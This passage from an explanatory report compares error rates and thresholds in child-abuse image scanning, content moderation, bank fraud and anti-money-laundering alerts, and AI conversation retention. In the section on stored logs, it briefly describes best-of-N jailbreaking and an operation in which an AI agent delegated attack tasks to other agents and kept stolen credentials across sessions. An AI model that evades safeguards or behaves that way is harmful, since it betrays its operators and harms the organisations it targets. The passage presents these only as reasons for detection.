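Most of the mistakes are probably in the second row. At Google's and Yubo's error rates for 2024, about 70 of the hash matches and 260 of the classifier's reports would be wrong, so the classifier's 13% of the reports would contain almost 80% of the errors. The real numbers could be much lower if employees check the classifier's flags before Anthropic reports them. Yubo's error rate is also an imperfect comparison because its classifiers mostly look for grooming, which is a different task.

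OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, more than eight times as many, and doesn't break them down by type of detector. ChatGPT has far more users and the two companies may count differently, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT users are more likely to be offenders. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company uses hashes to detect known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to detect new ones. It reports requests as well as uploads, so its total can include users who asked ChatGPT for an abusive image and were refused.

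One person can also account for many reports. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies combine everything about one user or incident in a single report instead of reporting each file separately. OpenAI's own 126,597 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, or about one per report. Either nearly every reported user had only one item, or OpenAI was still filing many reports that it could have combined.

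### From a report to a suspect

Even a correct report may not identify someone who meant to exploit a child. In 2021 Facebook described a review of 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC for sharing abuse material. It estimated that more than three-quarters of these users had shared the images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing them can still be a crime, but the police would treat these users very differently from abusers.

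Police forces assess the reports they receive, but each reports a different measure:

| Country and year | Reports | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 52% | Relevant to a crime under German law |
| Switzerland, early 2020s | – | about 20% | Relevant to a crime under Swiss law |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% | Confirmed by police as child abuse material |
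| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 10% | Suitable for police action |
| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 19% | Cases opened, as a share of reports |

According to Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), 106,353 of the 205,728 reports that NCMEC sent were relevant. A Bundestag document lists 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, about half of that year's total. The remaining reports were not necessarily detector errors, because an image that a company must report in the United States may be legal in Germany.

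Not every relevant report leads to a separate investigation either. The head of the BKA said that it passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine many reports about the same person, so some of the other 90,000 relevant reports may be part of these cases. He also said that the police identify a suspect from 75% of leads.

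The Irish figures are older but more detailed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained them from the police in 2022. Officers had confirmed 852 of the 4,192 reports as child abuse material and could act on 409. They classed another 471, or 11%, as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. The remaining two-thirds fell into neither group. The police kept personal data even about people they had cleared. Ireland told the European Commission that it received 13,334 reports in 2024, but did not say how many were actionable.

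In Switzerland the federal police screen NCMEC's reports, and the cantons investigate. In the early 2020s the police estimated that about 80% of the reports were irrelevant, a figure that opponents of scanning still quote. Automated reporting can also inflate a count. The public hotline of Kinderschutz Schweiz, a children's charity, recorded 4,472 reports of web addresses in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. The charity attributes the higher 2024 figure mainly to a temporary wave of automated reports, which the federal police found irrelevant to any crime.

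In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases police opened fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. Other national figures are barely usable. For example, NCMEC counted 235,310 reports concerning Poland for 2022, while the Polish authorities told the Commission they had received 145.

### A father's medical photographs

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals became swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account.

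Two days later, Google closed the account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. The pictures were new, so a classifier, not a hash match, had flagged them. An employee reviewed them before Google reported Mark to NCMEC. The employee did not see the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis, so human review failed for the same reason a second classifier might have.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to tell Mark, but Google had cut off Mark's email address and his phone number, which was on Google's mobile service. Mark sent Google the police report and asked again for his account back. Google refused, and he lost more than a decade of email, contacts and family photographs.

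Google stood by its decision, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and that the account also contained a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember making the video but thought it probably showed a private family moment. The police had stronger evidence than the reviewers because they had access to the whole account, and they found no crime.

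Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had also photographed his son for a doctor. The police cleared him too, and he also lost his account. NCMEC counted both boys among the more than 4,000 possible new victims it identified in 2021. A false positive can therefore stay in the statistics as a possible victim unless somebody corrects the record after the police close the case. Hill reported in 2023 that Google had changed its appeals process to let accused users submit evidence of their innocence.

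### The European dispute over private messages

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, including from the companies that carry them. From 2021, a temporary exception let companies voluntarily scan messages for child abuse. It lapsed after 3 April 2026 because Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, blames governments and the Commission for refusing to add safeguards.

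In July the EU restored the exception through a new regulation, valid until 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The regulation applies to messages between people, so it probably does not cover what somebody writes to Claude or ChatGPT.

The EU is also negotiating a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and critics call "chat control". *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the negotiating positions recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable. Most governments want voluntary scanning to become permanent, and at least nine want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known images. Parliament wants companies to search only for known images, only among specific suspects, and only with prior approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*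 (Rudl, 2026) reports that this approval would come from a judge.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's own device before encrypting it. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the July regulation stays in force.

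Child-protection organisations argue that scanning finds abuse that would otherwise stay hidden. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies abuse images, describes hash matching as effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. According to the Commission, the number of reports about the EU that NCMEC received from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC partly attributes a similar worldwide fall to encryption and to companies ending their detection, so the EU drop is poor evidence that abuse declined.

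Cryptographers have objected most strongly to scanning on people's devices. In a 2021 paper, a group of them argued that this amounts to bulk interception, because software would inspect everyone's messages, whether or not they were suspected of anything. Software that searches for abuse images could also search for other material if a government demanded it. When a 2025 draft dropped mandatory scanning on devices, security experts welcomed the change but warned that voluntary scanning still carried serious risks for society, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. Nearly 600 scientists signed another letter against untargeted scanning before the December talks, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

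The error rates support treating known images differently from new images and grooming. Hash matching for known images makes few mistakes even across billions of files, while classifiers for new images and grooming would wrongly expose many more private conversations to reviewers. But a rule limited to known images would miss some children who might still be rescued. One compromise would be to use the classifiers only where the base rate is high, such as on accounts that already have a confirmed hash match or that several children have reported.

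The German Bar Association objects to scanning the messages of people nobody suspects, and that objection would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake. The association's president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that making scanning voluntary for companies does not make mass surveillance lawful. He would allow a search only with concrete suspicion and a judge's order. But when the messages are the only evidence of abuse, a judge would have no grounds for suspicion before they are searched, so targeted searches would depend more on reports from victims, other users and undercover investigators.

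The available statistics don't settle the dispute either. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes the Commission's evaluation that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*). From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under the July regulation must publish their number of hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Those figures will be more useful if companies report each detection method separately, which they did not do for 2023 and 2024.

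### Meta raises its thresholds

Companies that moderate public posts must set thresholds for many kinds of content. In January 2025 Meta decided that it had been removing too much. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would put its precision at about 80% to 90%. At 3 million removals a day, 300,000 to 600,000 would have been mistakes.

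Meta kept automated searches for illegal and severe violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the content. It would also require much higher confidence before removing a post, and in some cases use a language model as a second check. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the changes meant Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

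In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Prevalence, the share of content views that went to violating content, rose slightly on Facebook. It went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a surge of such posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. The increase for violent and graphic content was only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points of all views, but it raised that content's share by roughly 30% to 50%.

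If Meta removed half as many posts and the same share of removals were wrong, it would make half as many mistakes, so a fall in mistakes doesn't show that its removals became more accurate. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Up to about one removal in ten on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram could therefore still be wrong, which is within or close to the range Kaplan had given before the change. The figures may not use the same method, but they suggest that much of the drop in mistakes came from removing fewer posts.

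In April 2025 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, wrote that Meta had announced the new rules "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in some countries, particularly during a crisis.

One of the Board's decisions that month shows the risk of acting too little. It concerned three posts that encouraged or supported violence during the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. Users had reported the posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up, and no person reviewed them until the Board took the cases. The January change did not cause these mistakes, because the riots happened before it. But the mistakes show that Meta can't rely on user reports unless someone reads them.

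### Severity, notice, appeal and audit

Meta sets its thresholds according to how much harm missed content could do. This leads to more detection of child abuse, but a false accusation of it also does more damage than almost any other moderation mistake. In the summer of 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users who said Meta had wrongly closed their accounts for child sexual exploitation. Several regained their accounts only after journalists asked about their cases.

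A company can reduce this risk by setting a separate threshold for each action. Blocking an upload for a few hours does little harm to an innocent user, so a classifier's flag may be enough. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police should require a person's confirmation. In April 2026, OpenAI recommended human review before a report, partly because automated or low-confidence reports take up investigators' time. For new images, Mark's case shows that the reviewer may also need to ask the user for an explanation.

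Asking the user isn't always safe, since a warning could lead a real abuser to destroy evidence or threaten a child. The police therefore have good reason to delay a notice while they investigate, but not once they have closed the case. The user should then learn what the company flagged, which kind of detector found it and who received the report. The police could also send their conclusion to the company, so a cleared user wouldn't have to find the paperwork and persuade the company to read it.

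An appeal also needs to allow new evidence, or a second reviewer may repeat the first one's error. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process fell short of EU law because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users support an appeal with explanations or documents (Werner, 2025, *EU Commission Finds TikTok and Meta in Preliminary Breach*). A parent in Mark's position would have had no way to submit the doctor's notes.

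Appeals find only the mistakes that users contest, so a company also needs outside auditors to check a random sample of its decisions. For most kinds of moderation, the main obstacles are privacy and money, but possessing child abuse images is a crime. OpenAI notes that US law prohibits testing a model with such images, even simulated ones, and wants legal protection for responsible testing. Until lawmakers provide it, the practical auditors are organisations that are already allowed to handle the material, such as NCMEC or the police. They could check a sample of each company's reports, measure its classifier's recall on confirmed images that its developers had never seen, and measure false positives on ordinary family photographs. They could also recheck entries in the hash databases, because one harmless picture added by mistake would produce a false match at every company that uses the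 list.

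## Bank alerts for fraud and money laundering

Meta set its new thresholds by judging which mistakes mattered most. A bank can calculate its threshold for card fraud alerts because it knows roughly how much each kind of mistake costs and soon learns which alerts were right. Banks also search customers' payments for money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as legitimate income, but they rarely find out whether those alerts were right, and the government can fine them for failing to report suspicious payments.

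### Learning from customers' complaints

Card fraud is rare, but much more common than planned violence. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a study of how to prioritise alerts, uses 284,807 card transactions, of which 482, or about one in 590, were fraudulent. The detector from the first worked example, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would have a precision of 60% on these transactions, compared with 8.3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

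The bank also finds out when the detector was wrong. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators check the alerts and label each transaction as fraud or genuine. One classifier learns from these recent labels, another learns from older transactions, and the system combines their scores. For transactions that raised no alert, the bank relies on customers, who report unauthorised charges days or weeks later, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that most genuine transactions get their label only after a fixed period.

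A bank can therefore fill in all four cells of the table in the worked example, including missed fraud, which an AI company can rarely count. The numbers are still not exact. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements. If they overlook a theft, the bank records it as a genuine purchase and overestimates its recall.

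### Acting on a small probability

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the bank blocks the payment, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the payment through, the expected loss is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

act if p > F / (F + M)

In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of 80%. In fraud detection, a miss usually costs more. If a false alarm costs €5 and a miss costs €495, the threshold for blocking a payment is a 1% probability of fraud. A payment exactly at that threshold is harmless 99 times in 100. Above it, blocking saves the bank money on average. Most blocked payments will be well above the threshold, so more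 than 1% of them will be fraudulent.

Low precision can therefore be a sensible choice rather than a sign of a bad detector. Hu's cost formula uses the ratio of M to F as the weight.

The cost of missing a fraudulent bank transfer depends on its amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets a separate fraud-probability threshold for each transfer, equal to the cost of a check divided by the sum at risk. A €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so it is worth checking if a check costs less than that, even though the transfer is probably legitimate. A €20 transfer with the same chance has an expected loss of €2, which is unlikely to justify an investigator's time.

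### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities. A score calibrated on test data that is half fraud greatly overstates the risk of an ordinary payment, so a bank that relied on it would block far too many payments. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) raises the further objection that the rule requires a decision on every case. It considers letting the detector abstain when its prediction is uncertain and pass the case to a person.

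A bank may also leave other people's losses out of F. If the false alarm that costs the bank €5 also costs a stranded traveller €45, the full cost is €50, which raises the threshold from 1% to about 9%. A bank that counts only its own €5 will wrongly block payments with a 1% to 9% chance of fraud. Competition reduces this problem, because an annoyed customer can switch to another card.

Staff numbers can matter more than costs when a bank decides which payments to check. If 5,000 payments a day exceed the threshold and investigators can check only 200, the bank should choose the 200 where a check would save the most money. The shortage also limits the data available for training the detector. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), reliable fraud labels arrive weeks or months late and remain incomplete because there are too few investigators.

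Criminals also adapt to a bank's checks, for example by making many small transfers once they work out that it checks large ones more closely. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes how a limited supply of stolen cards makes it hard for thieves to probe these checks. They also often can't tell straight away whether a payment aroused suspicion, because an investigator may look at it before the bank blocks the card. Probing a chatbot's classifier is easier, because a new account may be free and a refusal appears at once.

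### From a cash deposit to a suspicious activity report

Money laundering rarely produces a complaint, because the sender and recipient both want the payment to go through. US law instead requires banks to look for it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report every customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more that it suspects of breaking certain rules.

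Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday. The bank's software raises an alert, because splitting up cash to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold is illegal even if the money was earned legally. An analyst compares the deposits with the café's usual takings and may ask the owner where the money came from.

According to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, deposits close to the limit are not enough on their own to require a report. The bank has to file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the owner was trying to avoid the cash report. It has 30 days from first noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the analyst concludes that the café is simply busy, the bank can close the alert without recording why.

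A report goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 police, regulatory and security agencies can search directly. The bank must not tell the café owner about the report, and will probably never learn whether anybody used it.

### Alerts, reports and follow-up

The most detailed figures on alerts come from the banks themselves. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*:

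| Stage, 19 banks in 2017 | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | over 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports that led to a follow-up inquiry | no total given | median of 4%, at banks that kept records |

The banks therefore dismissed up to 96% of their alerts. The share may be lower because one report can cover several alerts. If the median follow-up rate applied to all 19 banks, the police or another agency contacted the bank about roughly 26,000 reports, or one report for every 625 alerts.

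The institute wants lighter rules, so it benefits from figures that make the current ones look wasteful. But *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), an academic review, also cites false positives above 95% for rule-based monitoring, compared with below 3% for a machine-learning system. These figures are not comparable if the first is a share of alerts and the second a share of harmless transactions. A model trained on a bank's past decisions also learns which customers the bank would report, who are not necessarily the ones laundering money.

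The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) has kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million for the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the totals probably differ mostly because they include different sets of reports.

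FinCEN does not give the share of these reports that helped a case. According to its review, about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of that year's total, concerned people under investigation in five FBI programmes. Other agencies also use the reports, so 0.4% is not the share of reports that proved useful.

Investigators usually quote a much higher number, the share of investigations whose main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing. It was 88.6% for the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year. The banks' 4% is the share of reports that drew an inquiry, so both figures can be true. For example, 3,000 investigations could each have a report while millions of other reports drew no inquiry. Only about one in ten of the tax investigators' cases began with a SAR.

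The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the system, compared the 5,957 arrests that the FBI linked to bank filings with 28.7 million filings of all kinds, or about one arrest per 4,800 filings. Three-quarters of those filings were routine cash reports, which do not depend on any suspicion of wrongdoing. Compared with SARs alone, the same arrests come to about one per 800 reports, and this ratio still excludes arrests by other agencies.

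### The case for an archive

Law enforcement agencies reply that a report can become useful long after a bank files it. One report about the café owner means little, but it may matter two years later if two other banks report cash deposits by the same person. An investigator who finds all three reports in a search may never phone the banks, so the banks' count of follow-up inquiries would not include this use. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes Guy Ficco, the head of the tax authority's criminal investigators, calling the filings "often the first signal that something isn't right".

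The best independent evidence that law enforcement uses bank filings comes from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used the filings in their work between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or to widen an existing investigation.

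Other evidence that the archive is useful is weaker. FinCEN reports that about 90% of the users who answered its survey found the data valuable, but warns that low response rates may limit the value of the results. Cato objects that investigators will naturally value free information. FinCEN also counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, but that total would include searches that found nothing useful.

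GAO measured the use of routine cash reports more directly. Agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). That figure excludes many searches because some agencies search copies of the data in their own systems. Those searches made up 96% of the total in fiscal 2025.

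The possibility of later use could justify storing a report on anybody. To decide where to set the threshold, FinCEN would need to know how much the least suspicious reports add to investigations. It could draw a random sample of SARs from five years ago, including those based on the weakest suspicions, and trace which ones gave an investigator information that was not available elsewhere.

### Defensive filing

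A bank loses some staff time when it needlessly reports the café owner. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 large banks and put the work at 21.41 hours per report, which would cost about $1,300 at an assumed $60 an hour. Failing to report a real launderer, however, can lead to a penalty. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, including one on TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

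If a missed report cost the bank $130,000 on average, the bank would, under the cost rule, report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a launderer. This calculation leaves out the harm to the customer and the time the police spend on useless reports, because neither falls on the bank. Reporting customers mainly to protect the bank is called defensive filing. The law firm King & Spalding argues in *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* that such reports overwhelm the authorities and make real laundering harder to fight.

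Regulators inspect banks routinely but seldom impose large fines. GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall compliance programme. Greg Baer, who represented large banks at a 2018 Senate hearing, complained that examiners neither know about nor consider a bank's successes in helping the police, and instead judge what they can count, such as the number of alerts and reports (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* similarly says that reviewers assess a report's quality by whether it is clear and complete, not by whether it helped a case.

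To file fewer and better reports, a bank would need to know which of its past reports were useful. GAO noted in 2019 that the Treasury and some police agencies had measured the reports' usefulness but did not consistently share the results, according to MSB Association's *GAO Releases recommendations for FinCEN* (2019). Three years later, GAO found that FinCEN received only limited data on how agencies used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

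### Closed accounts and secret reports

A report can also lead the bank to close the customer's account. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article, argues that filing a report has never been neutral, because the bank formally records that the customer is a higher risk. If the bank keeps the customer and the suspicion proves right, examiners will ask why it did nothing. The bank loses little by closing a small account. GAO found that the banks it studied limited their higher-risk business to keep compliance costs down. FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and penalties but not closed accounts, so it does not show how many harmless customers lose theirs.

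The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, or to disclose anything that would reveal a report. FinCEN and four other regulators explain why in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026): disclosure could warn a suspect, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. But secrecy also prevents an innocent customer from challenging a report, whereas a banned Claude user knows about the ban and can appeal.

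The statement, issued on 2 September, clarifies that a bank may discuss the transactions that worried it, ask a customer where money came from and explain that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) notes that the law had not changed and that the regulators were responding to confusion among banks. The café owner's bank could now ask for till receipts before closing the account. But the statement does not require banks to have such conversations, and the owner still could not find out whether the bank had filed a report.

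Banks may also discuss the underlying facts with each other. In June, FinCEN specified which fraud data they can share in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). Sharing helps stop thieves who move between banks, but it can also spread a mistaken suspicion about an honest customer from one bank to another.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to reduce the pressure on banks to over-report. In October 2025 they confirmed that a bank does not need a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. The Treasury said in the announcement that it wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN (2025)).

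In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, with new rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes. Supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML/CFT Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), however, finds that many core elements restate existing law and supervisors' expectations.

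If banks believed that one missed report would not lead to a fine, they would set a higher threshold for reporting, but they still would not learn which of their reports were right. Congress asked for more "feedback among financial institutions, regulators, and law enforcement" in a 2020 law, and neither looser supervision nor less paperwork provides it.

The Treasury is also considering higher dollar limits for cash reports and SARs, and rules that account for how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). GAO's 2020 study cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling both limits would have cut cash reports by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. Police agencies worried about losing intelligence. A higher dollar limit is also a crude filter, because it selects by the size of the sum, regardless of how strong the suspicion is. The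 length of the relationship is a better guide to the base rate, but launderers can recruit people with old accounts to move money for them, and some of those people don't realise what they are doing.

### Which system AI misuse detection resembles

Some misuse of AI produces a victim who complains to the company, as card fraud does. Most of it does not:

| Misuse | Who could tell whether a flag was right | Closer to |
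|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen account | The owner, who complains to the AI company | Card fraud |
| Scams written with AI | Victims, who complain to their bank or the police | Between the two |
| Cyberattacks | Victims, who may not know which model the attacker used | Money laundering |
| Planned violence | The police, who may not tell the company | Money laundering |
| Biological weapons | Possibly nobody | Money laundering, with even less feedback |

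Banks and phone companies have evidence of scams that AI companies lack, because they collect the fraudulent messages that victims receive. An AI company could compare those messages with conversations it had flagged or missed, but it would have to search the stored conversations of many innocent users.

A visible fallback, like the one in Claude Fable 5, gives an AI developer one of the two kinds of feedback a card company gets. Users report some false positives, but an attacker who gets an answer will not report the miss.

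A trained reviewer can confirm a match to a known image of child abuse by looking at the picture, without waiting for an outcome, so these matches resemble neither fraud alerts nor money laundering alerts. New images are more like money laundering alerts, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from the picture alone whether it shows abuse, as in Mark's case.

AI companies have the same lopsided incentive to report planned violence as banks have to file SARs, even where no law requires a report. After Tumbler Ridge, missing an attacker can bring a company dozens of lawsuits, while a mistaken referral costs it almost nothing. By the cost rule, the looser referral rule in the earlier illustration is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is at least 224 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person. For a company that counts only its own costs, the ratio will easily exceed 224.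 But the secrecy rules for banks do not apply to AI companies, so they could later tell a user about a mistaken referral.

The rule can't be used for biological weapons. If a miss were 100 million times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be a probability of 1 in 100 million, and no company has enough confirmed cases to calibrate a score at that level. A company can still reduce the harm from each false alarm, as Anthropic does with fallbacks and verified access.

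## Stored conversations: retention, courts and government requests

AI companies store conversations partly because a weak suspicion can become useful when later evidence matches it. FinCEN keeps banks' reports of suspicious activity for years for the same reason. But a stored conversation can leak, and a court may order the company to keep it or hand it over, even if the user has deleted it.

### Why detection needs stored logs

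Conversation-level detection works only if the AI company still has the earlier messages. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A detector cannot connect the two conversations if it discards each request after checking it.

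Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Most of these prompts may look unremarkable when checked one at a time, but a reviewer can see 300 near-copies in a row in a stored log.

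Some misuse is spread across several accounts or hidden inside a legitimate one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that stolen business logins are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

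Stored text can also protect users. Reviewers can clear a mistaken flag only if they can read the text that caused it, so a user who appeals a ban after five weeks needs the conversation to still be on file. The company must also keep at least a sample of unflagged conversations to measure recall.

### How long companies keep conversations

OpenAI sets out its rules for ChatGPT in OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and those for its API in OpenAI's *Your data*. The periods for Claude's consumer plans come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

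| Record | ChatGPT | OpenAI API, by default | Claude, consumer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted conversation | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in the same logs | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged conversation | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |
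| Safety score | No separate period given | Up to 30 days | Up to 7 years |

All of these periods can be longer if the law requires it. Anthropic may also keep conversations in de-identified form for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*.

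Under the rules in force in 2025, Google kept Gemini app chats for 18 months unless the user chose another period. It kept chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original.

A flag can also change how a company uses a conversation. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to privacy policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content even if the user has opted out of training. If a classifier wrongly flags a conversation, the user therefore loses part of that opt-out.

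Some business customers have a stronger arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider stores neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, so that an employee can check them. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the conversations its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

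### An archive of mostly harmless conversations

Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer than any other consumer conversations whose storage period it alone controls. If most flags are wrong, most of these flagged conversations are harmless.

Suppose the 10 million conversations in the first worked example are one day's traffic, and that every user deletes every chat immediately. The detector flags 10,899 conversations a day, of which 9,999 are harmless. Multiplying each daily number by the storage period gives the size of the archive once it has stopped growing:

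| Record | Added per day | Kept for | Stored at any time | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 9,989,101 | 30 days | 300 million | more than 99.99% |
| Flagged conversations | 10,899 | 2 years | 8.0 million | 7.3 million (92%) |
| Scores of flagged conversations | 10,899 | 7 years | 27.8 million | 25.5 million (92%) |

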